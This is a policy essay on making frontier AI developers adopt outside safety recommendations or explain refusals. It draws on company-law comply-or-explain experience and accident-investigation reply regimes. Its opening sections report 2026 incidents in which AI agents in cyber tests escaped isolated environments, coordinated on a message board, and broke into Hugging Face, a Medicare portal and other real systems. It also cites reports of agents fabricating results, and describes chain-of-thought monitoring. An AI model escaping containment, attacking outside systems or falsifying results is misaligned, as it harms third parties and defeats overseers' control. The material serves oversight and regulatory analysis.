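# Requiring frontier AI developers to follow safety recommendations or explain a refusal

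## Safety recommendations and what regulators can do with them

A safety recommendation is non-binding advice from a public authority or outside evaluator that a named AI developer take a specific measure. The authority might find that a company's test environment leaks onto the internet, or that a simple trick bypasses the filters on a released model, and propose a remedy. The company may make the change, decline because it thinks the remedy is wrong or too expensive, or not answer. Unless a law requires more, the company doesn't have to do anything further. Legislators who want to require more have several options. One is a duty to adopt the recommendation or give reasons for declining it, which has been used for longer in company law, finance and accident investigation than in AI.

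*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier developers as organisations that design and train complete frontier AI systems, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Under this definition, safety recommendations could be addressed to only a handful of private companies, and not to firms that build products on someone else's model. A statute needs a more precise criterion, usually training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, and the US executive order of 2023 used 10^26. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk, so a threshold of this kind works as a first filter.

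An external evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a public body. METR, a research organisation that studies what AI agents can do on their own, is independent of both governments and developers, while Irregular is a contractor that supplies test environments to Anthropic. Some of what these evaluators examine never reaches customers. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without release. A law that applies only to released products does not cover this use.

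### The incidents of summer 2026

Three disclosures between July and September 2026 made the question urgent. In July OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped their isolated environment through an internal server for software packages, reached the internet, and from 11 July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In an inquiry for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board and about 700 in the attack. Most of this activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, according to an update to its first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). The news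 led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April, because a misconfiguration had left a supposedly sealed environment open to the internet. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The last case to come to light was in Australia, where on 19 June, local time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, and on 10 September OpenAI emailed the responsible agency at an address for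 tip-offs from the public. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records.

### From private advice to a licence

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the protections its public products have. It later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold with the production system prompt and software harness in place. Suppose an evaluator had noticed the missing protections in the spring and recommended that OpenAI run internal cyber tests with the same safeguards as the released product. The advice looks sensible, but a developer would also have a legitimate reason to decline it, since both OpenAI and Anthropic switch safeguards off in such tests to learn what the underlying model can do. What happens next depends on how binding the recommendation is.

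If an evaluator gives its recommendations only to the company, the company decides what to do and neither side has to prove its case. Private messages can still matter. According to a later disclosure by OpenAI, AISI told the company on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had in some cases gone beyond the permitted scope of the institute's own tests. But outsiders who never learn of a recommendation cannot ask what became of it, so the company risks little by staying silent.

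When an evaluator publishes its recommendations, the public can see them, but the company still decides whether to follow them, and publication alone does not oblige it to respond. In practice the evaluator has to prove its case to customers, journalists and legislators, often without being free to show them the company's evidence. Public advice may also be addressed to people who cannot fix the problem at its source. Three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cybersecurity agency, published a notice for businesses and public bodies about the risks of such systems. METR addressed developers more directly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, including escapes from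 test environments, fabricated results and actions that users had not wanted. METR called on companies to track such incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and training data.

A duty to reply requires only that the company state, by a fixed date, whether it accepts a safety recommendation. The company still makes the decision and need not justify it. To establish a breach, the regulator need only show that the date passed without an answer, which is very easy to prove.

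Under a comply-or-explain duty, the company still decides whether to adopt a measure, but it must justify a refusal. In the example, OpenAI could have answered that production safeguards would spoil the measurement, and that it would instead run its chain-of-thought monitors (automated systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct) on every test. That would have been a good answer. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, though the estimate is for the system it was running in August, after it had studied the attack. Without the offer of monitoring, the answer would have been poor, and someone has to be able to tell good answers from poor ones.

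Under a binding order, the authority makes the decision instead of the developer and takes on most of the burden of proof. It normally has to show that it has the legal power, that the risk is real and that the measure fits the risk, well enough to survive an appeal. Under a licensing system, the burden falls on the developer, because the law forbids the activity until the developer has shown that it is safe enough, and any doubt counts against the application.

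An applicant would need a document like the safety cases that Buhl and colleagues propose. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. The developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer tests it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator receives the result. In Buhl and colleagues' illustrative sketch, the developer has to show that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths.

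### Why a regulator might stop short of an order

Probably no one could honestly show that for a highly capable model. Buhl and colleagues themselves wrote in 2024 that the methods were at an early stage and that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Even more basic practices are unsettled. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes OpenAI's statement that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, the industry's word for unintended behaviour by AI. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, having just been criticised for late disclosure, but practice did vary that summer. OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia what it had found, while Anthropic notified its victims within three days of identifying the incidents.

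An authority that issues orders in these conditions will sometimes order the wrong thing. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI's security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the package server, and the cyber tests resumed. By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. If a regulator had ordered exactly those repairs, OpenAI would have complied fully, the same attack would still have happened within the week, and the company could have cited the order in its defence. An order to keep production safeguards on during every test would also do harm, because the tests would understate what the models can do, and developers rely on those tests to decide which safeguards a release needs.

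Wijk and his co-authors had unusually good access for outside researchers. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the range of dates they could examine, and its plans for fixing the problem were outside their scope. A regulator without standing access would start with less information than they had.

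The argument from superior knowledge is weaker than it looks, though, because a company's decision-makers may lack information that others in the company have. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how far the agents' communication went or what it meant. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test environment was open. Once staff began to look, they found suspicious transcripts on the first day and identified all three incidents by the second.

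A duty to answer is most useful where knowledge is available to a regulator that asks for it. The regulator has to ask a good question and recognise a bad answer, but it does not need to know the right remedy.

### Principles, rules and the case for compulsion

The opposing view is that some risks are too severe to leave to the judgement of the company that creates them. Schuett and colleagues applied an older debate about regulating through principles or rules to frontier AI. A principle states an aim, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while a rule prescribes conduct, such as testing for dangerous capabilities under a particular protocol. Compared with principles, rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who is unsure which conduct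 would serve its aim.

Their advice is to begin mainly with mandatory principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, build up regulatory capacity urgently, and move towards rules over time. They rest it on seven assumptions:

- the risks are poorly understood and change fast;
- many safety practices are still immature;
- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
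- developers' incentives diverge from the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules;
- developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

Anyone who rejects these assumptions, they accept, may have reason to prefer a more rules-heavy approach.

Advocates of rules can draw some support from the events of 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every internet path before testing and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal its problem sooner. Neither measure needs a research breakthrough, and legislators could require both today. Schuett and colleagues think some requirements could already take the form of rules.

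A harder problem for any duty to explain is that harm can happen faster than a regulator and a developer can exchange letters. Agents set up the July message board on the 8th and had administrator-level access to several Hugging Face clusters by the 12th. A regulator needs the power to stop harm in progress.

Incentives matter too, because the harm in all three cases fell on outsiders who had no say in the tests. The investigators also relied on companies' goodwill for access. Wijk and colleagues write that they feared discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted legislation to force companies to admit investigators after incidents above a set severity.

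These are strong arguments for binding requirements but weaker ones for detailed rules, because a requirement can be binding without being detailed. Schuett and colleagues favour principles that would bind developers, and a safety recommendation can be very precise without binding anyone. Detailed rules can also fail where the stakes are high. Buhl and colleagues recount that safety assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to mean following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push developers to assess their systems as a whole, and safety cases grew out of that criticism. Critics of safety cases warn of false assurance, and there is little empirical evidence on how well they work.

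Australia has since moved towards binding rules. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, citing the BBC, reports that a government review made 18 proposals, including new safety standards, mandatory incident reports within clear time limits, and a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". The government accepted the proposals, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), but its announcement gave no time limits or penalties. The offence would apply when a company's model engages in harmful activity and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent the harm. Courts would have to decide case by case what counts as "reasonable measures". A prosecutor would probably look early on for a specific recommendation that the company had received beforehand and rejected without a good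 reason.

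## What comply or explain means, and how it has worked in company law

Under a comply-or-explain duty, the measure comes from someone other than the company, and the company breaches the duty only if it neither adopts the measure nor explains why not. A company that explains has therefore also complied with the duty, which is why Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, preferred the name "apply or explain".

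Company law mostly uses a code-based duty, under which many companies report against one general code. Its writers have not examined any particular company, so they expect some to have good reasons to depart from it. Under a recommendation-based duty, also called "act or explain", an authority addresses a measure to one organisation, usually after looking into its affairs. For example, an accident investigator might recommend a new brake check to a single train operator. Unusual circumstances can justify departing from a code, but they are a weak reason to refuse a recommendation that someone wrote with those circumstances in view.

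The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 contains a stricter form of comply or explain, in which a company must follow the code or show that it has done something equivalent. The Act requires social media companies and other online services to protect their users from illegal content, and children from harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, publishes codes of practice with recommended measures, and a provider that takes those measures is treated as having met the corresponding duty. A provider may take other measures, but it must keep a written record of which recommended measures it has not taken, what it has done instead, how that fulfils the duty, and how it took account of users' freedom of expression and privacy.

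Under this form, the provider can reject Ofcom's method but not its aim, so it cannot refuse a measure just by saying it thought the measure unnecessary. If the substitute fails to meet the duty, Ofcom can fine the provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In the earlier example of OpenAI's cyber tests, monitoring would be acceptable only if OpenAI could show that it gave enough protection.

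### Why publishing a safety policy is different

Some laws require a company to publish its own safety policy and perhaps to follow it. This differs from comply or explain, though people sometimes call it that, because nobody outside the company sets the standard. Suppose a developer's policy does not mention safeguards during internal cyber tests. Nobody has asked the developer to use them, so it has not refused anything and does not have to explain the omission. Readers would have to notice the gap themselves. If the law also requires the developer to follow its published policy, the developer has an incentive to promise little in it.

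A small change to the statute would turn this into a comply-or-explain duty. The statute could name an outside standard and let the developer write the policy it wanted, as long as the developer listed every departure from that standard, including omissions, and gave reasons.

### The Cadbury Report and the listing rules

The code-based form arose from a loss of confidence in British company accounts. Several large companies had failed unexpectedly, and scandals at the bank BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's businesses kept the subject in the news. In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury. The committee drew up a Code of Best Practice for company boards (Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance, 1992). Many people regard the code as the first comply-or-explain governance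 code, according to *Cadbury report*, a guide from the accountancy body ICAEW.

The committee wanted boards to have an audit committee and at least three non-executive directors, who sit on the board without managing the business. It also wanted responsibilities at the top to be clearly divided, so that no one person had unchecked power. It recommended that listed companies state whether they followed the Code, and give reasons for any departure, in their annual reports for years ending after 30 June 1993. The Code was voluntary, but the Stock Exchange intended to make the statement a condition of listing, and it could publicly censure a company that broke its listing obligations. Auditors would review the parts of the statement they could verify objectively.

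Later versions of the Code kept this arrangement. The Combined Code replaced Cadbury's in 1998. Under the listing rules, companies did not have to comply with it, but they had to say whether they had and, if not, why (Lexis Web, *Codes of Practice*). The duty to give reasons now comes from UKLR 6.6.6(6) (Flockhart, *Corporate reporting FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*). In the European Union, Directive 2006/46/EC requires listed companies to report on a governance code in the same way (European Commission, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2011)164*, 2011). Today's UK Corporate Governance Code also contains broad principles, which companies must "apply and explain", so they can refuse only the more detailed provisions.

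Cadbury's committee thought this would work better than a statute. It argued that legislation would set a minimum standard, and that boards would be more likely to follow the letter of the rules than their spirit. The committee relied on shareholders instead, an approach it called "market-based regulation". Shareholders would read the company's explanation and accept the departure if they found the explanation convincing. Otherwise, they could complain to the board, vote against its proposals or sell their shares. Pension funds, insurers and other institutions already owned most of the shares in quoted companies, and the committee hoped they would try to change a company with their votes before they thought of selling.

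Shareholders therefore apply the sufficiency test, the standard by which someone other than the company judges whether an explanation is good enough. They have little legal guidance, because no regulations cover what an explanation must contain, as Shrives and a co-author point out in their study of explanations under the Code. The committee did warn that legislation would probably follow if companies failed to back the Code.

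### What companies did with the choice

Most companies chose to comply. Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno followed 245 non-financial companies from the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies listed in London, from the end of 1998 to June 2004. They compared 1,286 annual reports with eight provisions of the Combined Code and found compliance in 84.7% of cases. The rate rose from 76.7% to 91.4% over the period. In 1998 fewer than one company in ten followed all eight provisions, and by 2004 more than half did. Compliance rose most, from 35% to 80%, on the provision that directors' contracts should have notice periods of a year or less.

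The explanations were much less impressive. In 17% of departures the company gave no reason at all, which broke the rules' only requirement. The researchers sorted the remaining explanations by whether they contained specific, verifiable facts about the company. GlaxoSmithKline gave such facts in 2002, when it defended longer contracts for its executives by describing its need to protect intellectual property and the terms its competitors offered. Reuters wrote in 1999 only that it had not named a senior independent director because it considered the appointment "unnecessary at present". Faure-Grimaud and colleagues estimate that in a hundred typical cases, about ninety companies complied, two departed without giving a reason, six gave an unconvincing explanation and two gave a specific one. Even this estimate is generous, because the researchers did not assess whether the specific reasons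 made business sense.

The Reuters sentence is boilerplate, or stock wording that would fit any company's report. It meets the formal duty to give a reason but does not help the reader judge the decision. A frontier developer could send the same sentence in response to almost any safety recommendation.

A claim of compliance can be just as uninformative. When the accountancy firm Grant Thornton reviewed FTSE 350 companies in 2009, 47% reported full compliance, but only 29% of those provided the disclosures needed to support the claim, according to the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2010). Explanations were poor outside Britain too. GUBERNA's *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance* summarises a 2009 study of 270 listed companies in 18 member states, which the advisory firm RiskMetrics led for the European Commission. Regulators and institutional shareholders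 widely supported comply or explain, Corporate Law and Governance's *Europe* (2009) reports, but the researchers found that most of the explanations they examined were not informative enough and that many member states did too little to monitor how companies applied their codes.

### Did shareholders read the explanations?

Cadbury's theory depends on readers reacting to what they read, and there is good evidence that many did not. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues built two imaginary portfolios, one of companies that complied or gave specific reasons for departing, and one of companies that departed with vague reasons or none. The first earned about 5% a year more. After the researchers adjusted for company size and the ratio of book value to market value, the gap exceeded 12%. If investors had used explanations to pick shares, their trades would have moved prices and narrowed the gap. The researchers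 concluded that investors had not fully noticed the difference, though the study did not control for momentum, the tendency of shares that have risen to keep rising.

The companies' behaviour also suggests this. Most repeated the same explanation each year until they switched to compliance. Any pressure from investors was to comply rather than to explain better.

Even that pressure often came late, as it did at the supermarket chain Morrisons. The company departed from six of the eight provisions, explained itself poorly and had no non-executive directors, but shareholders apparently did not object while the business did well. In 2004 it took over a rival, Safeway, then issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history and quickly followed it with three more. Shareholders, now losing money, demanded change, and the company appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and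 four more by September.

MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, found signs of the same pattern among FTSE 100 companies that repeatedly departed from the Code, where investors' tolerance appeared to be linked to the share price. Investors seem to have used the share price as a substitute for comparing a company's unusual board structure with the one in the Code, which is harder to do. MacNeil and Li call the link "prima facie", and their sample included only persistent offenders, so it cannot show how investors treat an occasional departure. Together with the Morrisons case, though, the study suggests that the audience's judgement depends on things that have little to do with the explanation.

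Studies disagree on whether following the Code makes a company perform better. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found no significant difference in returns between companies that complied and those that did not. Shabbir (2008), in *The UK Code of Corporate Governance*, used a detailed index of non-compliance for FTSE 350 companies from 2000 to 2003 and found higher shareholder returns at the more compliant ones. Shabbir also concluded that compliance drove performance, not the reverse. A legislator borrowing the method for AI can leave that dispute open, since good shareholder returns would not show that a model was safe.

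### The regulator starts to mark the explanations

The FRC, which maintains the Code, has tried to improve the explanations through guidance and annual reviews. In late 2011 it brought companies and senior investors together, and its *What constitutes an explanation under ‘comply or explain’?* (2012) argued that shareholders who merely tick boxes were less likely to reject a stronger explanation. Progress since then has been slow. In its 2023 review, quoted in FM magazine's *UK FRC*, the regulator complained of unexplained departures from the Code and boilerplate that did not convince the reader that the company benefited.

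The Code recommends that an outsider help to review the board's performance at least every three years. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) describes a company that had used an internal questionnaire and wrote, in the FRC's paraphrase, that anonymity was enough to produce honest feedback. The FRC wanted to know when the last external review took place, why there was none that year, what the company had done instead, what it had found, and whether it planned an external review in future. A reader can check most of those points, or return to them a year later.

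In the FRC's annual samples of 100 companies, the number that departed from at least one provision fell from 73 in 2022 to 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. It rose to 39 in 2026, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026) reports the FRC's view that this is close to the longer-term pattern of about a third. The rise does not prove that companies have become more willing to depart from the Code, because the FRC draws a new random sample each year and the 2026 review was the first under a revised Code.

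Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026) notes that nearly all of the companies that departed from the code in 2026 identified the provision concerned. Naming the provision is the easy part, because anyone can check whether a company has done it. The quality of the reasons was still inconsistent, thirty-four years after the Cadbury Report. Some companies described the risks of their approach, what they had done to reduce them and whether the arrangement was temporary, but others did not.

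### Is the flexibility worth having?

Defenders of the Code say that it can set a higher standard because companies may explain a departure, whereas a rule that binds everyone has to be set at a level every company can meet. Sir Win Bischoff, then chairman of the FRC, made this argument in a speech reported in *More scrutiny on the way for ‘comply or explain’* (Hinks, 2015). He added that 94% of companies in 2014 had followed all the provisions or all but one or two. The growth of compliance between 1998 and 2004 supports his argument. So does the case of GlaxoSmithKline, which a uniform rule would have forced into contracts that its board thought harmful.

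But the benefit exists only where companies have good reasons to depart and state them. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues tried to measure this by dividing the number of specific explanations for each provision by the number of silent departures. By this measure, flexibility was useful for the provision on the senior independent director, where companies gave a specific reason for more than 40% of departures. It was of little use for the rules that at least a third of the board be non-executive and that most of those directors be independent. Companies that departed from these two rules more often gave no explanation than a specific one, and 98% and 95% of companies, respectively, complied anyway. The researchers thought little would be lost by making both rules compulsory.

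MacNeil and Li think that the benefits of flexibility are overstated and that the Code could become part of ordinary company law. *Thirty Years and Done* (Cheffins and Reddy, 2022) argues for abolishing both the Code and comply or explain, because much of the Code's content is now irrelevant and expectations of disclosure and compliance have escalated. Too much compliance can also be a problem. Some boards find it simpler to follow a provision than to defend an alternative that would suit the company better, so they don't use the flexibility the Code gives them.

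British regulators still use the method. The Financial Conduct Authority had planned to make climate disclosures mandatory for listed companies under new sustainability standards. After consultation, it chose comply or explain for all parts of the standards, for accounting periods from January 2027, as Mondaq's *Corporate Law Update* (2026) reports.

The company-law record supports using comply or explain where companies often have good reasons not to follow a measure and those reasons differ from company to company. A binding rule is better where almost every company can follow the measure and hardly any has a good reason not to. Many recommendations about frontier models probably suit comply or explain, but a basic check that a sealed test environment has no internet access looks better suited to a binding rule.

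### The company's calculation

A simple inequality shows why a company might follow a measure that it is free to refuse. It follows the measure if

**K < E + pM + bF**

where

- K is the cost of following the measure, less any benefit to the company;
- E is the cost of preparing an explanation;
- p is the chance that the audience rejects the explanation;
- M is the commercial loss if it does;
- b is the chance that the authority uses its backstop power, such as an order, a fine or a suspension;
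- F is what that would cost the company.

The right-hand side is the expected cost of refusing. The inequality assumes that the company cares only about money, weighs risks by their average cost and explains any refusal. If nobody checks, the company can refuse without explaining and avoid even E.

In British company law b is close to zero. A company can face sanctions for giving no reason, but no authority orders it to adopt a provision because its reason was weak. Cadbury's threat of legislation did little to raise b for any single company, since a new statute would have applied to all of them, regardless of which ones had prompted it. The pressure to comply therefore had to come from pM. At Morrisons, p was low while profits were good, and it rose sharply after the profit warnings, although the company's explanations had not improved. Compliance could still reach 91% because many of the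 measures, such as adding a non-executive director, were cheap for a large company, so even a small pM can exceed K.

Safety measures for AI may be far more expensive. Suppose a developer receives a recommendation to monitor all of its internal agents continuously, which would cost $4 million. A short, vague explanation would cost $100,000 to write, and the developer expects a 10% chance that customers reject it, at a loss of $10 million. Whether customers of AI companies would react at all is uncertain. With no backstop power, refusing costs $0.1 million + 0.1 × $10 million = $1.1 million on average, so the developer refuses.

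Suppose the regulator can suspend the agents, which would cost the developer $40 million, and there is a 10% chance that it does so after a vague explanation. The expected cost of refusing rises by $4 million to $5.1 million, so the developer installs the monitoring. It would do so whenever the chance of suspension, b, exceeds (4 − 0.1 − 1)/40, or 7.25%. Without this backstop power, p would have to rise from 10% to more than 39% to have the same effect.

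A developer with a good alternative, by contrast, might spend $300,000 on a detailed explanation, which lowers the chance of rejection by customers to 5% and the chance of suspension to 2%. Refusing then has an expected cost of $0.3 million + $0.5 million + $0.8 million = $1.6 million, so it still pays to refuse and use the alternative. But this depends on the regulator being able to tell the two explanations apart. If it suspends one in ten refusing developers regardless of their explanations, the careful developer's expected cost rises to $4.8 million, and it will drop its alternative and buy the monitoring.

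## Deadlines for a written reply

An organisation with a duty to respond to recommendations usually has a fixed number of days to state in writing what it will do and by when, or why it will do nothing. Congress imposed such a duty on the US Department of Transportation in 1975, and newer ones apply to nuclear weapons sites, hospitals, financial regulators and online platforms.

### Who has to answer, and how fast

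The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States but cannot order anyone to act on its findings. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1135*, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each NTSB recommendation within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. The reply must include a timetable for anything the department adopts and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. This duty does not extend to airlines or manufacturers, though in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* the NTSB asks its other recipients to reply within 90 days too.

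The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), on air accidents, covers companies as well as public bodies. The recipient of a safety recommendation has 90 days to report what it has done or is considering, or to give reasons for doing nothing. The investigators then have 60 days to tell the recipient whether they find the reply adequate, a deadline most regimes leave out, and they must justify any disagreement with a decision not to act.

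The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency, advises the Department of Energy on safety at American nuclear weapons sites. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2286d, the Board sends the Secretary of Energy a draft of each recommendation 30 days before it sends the final version. The Board publishes the final version and invites public comments for 30 days. The Secretary then accepts or rejects the recommendation, in whole or in part.

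In England and Wales, coroners investigate violent, unnatural or unexplained deaths. A coroner who sees a risk of further deaths must by law send a report to whoever may be able to reduce that risk. The recipient must reply within 56 days, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. A coroner's report usually describes a concern and leaves the remedy to the recipient, so it is less specific than most safety recommendations.

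Financial regulators can require one another to follow a recommendation or explain a refusal. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, issues "act or explain" recommendations to governments and supervisors. In the United States, section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators, recommend stricter standards to a federal agency, which must explain in writing within 90 days if it declines. The Council has used this power sparingly. It proposed recommendations on money market funds in 2012, but the securities regulator adopted its own reforms in 2014, before the Council had finalized its proposal.

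Other regimes apply only to companies. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. When the auditor's opinion is not positive, the audit report must include operational recommendations, as the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains. The platform then has one month to adopt a written reply. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company created and funds, makes binding rulings on individual posts and non-binding recommendations about Meta's policies. Meta must answer the recommendations publicly within 60 days, according to the Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*. DORA, the EU's law on digital risks in finance, also gives critical technology providers 60 days to reply.

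| Authority | Addressee | Time to reply | Required content | Publication | If no reply comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | US Secretary of Transportation | 90 days (30 if urgent, under department policy) | Adopt all, part or none; timetable; reasons for refusal | Recommendation and reply in a free online database | No penalty in section 1135 |
| EU air accident investigators | Any public or private addressee | 90 days | Action taken or under consideration, with time needed; reasons for no action | Record in a central EU database | Depends on national law |
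| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | US Secretary of Energy | 45 days from publication, plus up to 45 | Accept or reject, in whole or part; planned action; views | Federal Register | No fine; the Board can complain to Congress |
| Coroners in England and Wales | Any person or body that may be able to act | 56 days; extension on request | Action taken or planned, or why none | Judiciary's website, in most cases | No penalty; official list of missing replies |
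| European Systemic Risk Board | EU bodies, governments, supervisors | Set in each recommendation | Action taken, or justification for inaction | Case by case | Board informs the European Parliament and the Council |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council | US financial regulators | 90 days | Adopt the standard or an acceptable similar one, or explain | Council reports to Congress | No fine |
| Auditors under the Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | One month | Measures; or reasons for refusal and any alternatives | Within three months of the reply | European Commission can fine the platform |
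| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta | 60 days | Public response to each recommendation | Yes | No legal penalty |

A reply deadline is clear only if it specifies when counting starts. The NTSB's 90 days run from receipt of the recommendation. A coroner's 56 days run from the date the report is sent, as the law firm Clyde & Co explains in *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026). Under the U.S. Code, the 45 days for replying to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board run from publication. The Secretary of Energy sees a draft before then, so with a full extension the Secretary has at least four months to consider a recommendation.

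### Public bodies are easier to ask

Most of the long-running regimes require one public body to reply to another, which affects the consequences of a refusal. A department's replies reach legislators who control its budget, while a company has to consider customers, competitors and possible plaintiffs. Google (2025) released its reply to its auditor in a "non-confidential version". A frontier developer would probably want to withhold far more, since a full answer could describe how to get around a safeguard.

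The public bodies that receive safety recommendations are often regulators. When the NTSB persuades the Department of Transportation, the department can write a rule that binds every airline. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is in a similar position, and most of the recommendations it receives concern procedures or regulations, according to its *Annual Safety Recommendations Review*. A frontier developer that accepts a recommendation changes only its own conduct, not its competitors'. The aviation record therefore shows that a duty to reply can work between an investigator and a regulator, but it is weaker evidence about what a company would do when a measure costs money and nobody can impose the same cost on its rivals.

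### Replied, accepted, implemented

An organisation can reply to a recommendation without accepting it, or accept it without changing anything. Anyone judging a rule that requires replies therefore has to count replies, acceptances and actual changes separately, although published figures often mix them.

Coroners issued 654 reports in 2025, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Coroner statistics for 2025 England and Wales*. Clyde & Co cite the Chief Coroner's finding that 16 reports from 2024 still lacked at least one reply, which would be 2 or 3% if the two years had similar totals. InquestIQ's *Recipient Scorecards*, an unofficial database, has much lower reply rates: 60% for the 803 reports sent to the Department of Health and Social Care, 62% for the 507 sent to NHS England and 78% for the 166 sent to the prison and probation service. But InquestIQ can count only replies that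 the judiciary has published, so a reply sent privately to the coroner appears as missing. The true rate probably lies between the two sources' figures. Neither source shows what share of replies arrived within 56 days, or whether a hospital or prison became safer.

No one is clearly responsible for following up on late replies. In March 2026 a member of parliament asked why two police bodies had not replied within the required 56 days in three cases. The minister answered that the MP should consider writing to the bodies himself (Home Office, *Police*, 2026). *The limits of PFD Reports* (2026), by the law firm Hill Dickinson, argues that reputational pressure alone is not enough and that the effect of the reports is unclear without enforceable follow-up.

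Meta replies reliably to the Oversight Board's recommendations, having responded to 326 by December 2025, according to Turner (2026) in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts "implementation or progress" on 74% of more than 300 recommendations since January 2021. That figure includes work that has only begun, so the share fully carried out must be lower. The Board requires Meta to provide proof of implementation. One measure Meta adopted was labeling images and videos made or altered by AI. The Board has nonetheless admitted to frustrations with Meta, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reports.

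Under the Digital Services Act, 19 providers published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. X's reply to an audit report of 1 September is dated the same month (X, 2025), which is some evidence that companies can meet a one-month deadline. Article 37(6) of the Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a platform that rejects a recommendation to give its reasons and set out any alternative measures it has taken. A frontier developer would have to write something similar.

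Results are harder to interpret. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) reports that the share of negative audit opinions fell from 11% to 6% between the first and second rounds. These opinions cover whether platforms met their legal obligations, not how many recommendations they carried out. The DSA Observatory also notes that the audit reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that platforms had defined themselves. A platform that helps set the benchmark can get a better result without improving its conduct.

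The regimes also differ in who decides whether a recommendation has been dealt with. At the NTSB, a recommendation stays "Open—Await Response" until the recipient has sent enough information for the NTSB to judge it, so a letter without that information doesn't change the status. The European Systemic Risk Board grades addressees on a scale from fully compliant to non-compliant, and separately judges whether those that did nothing have sufficiently explained why. The recipient of a coroner's report only has to send a reply of the required kind, and no official grades it.

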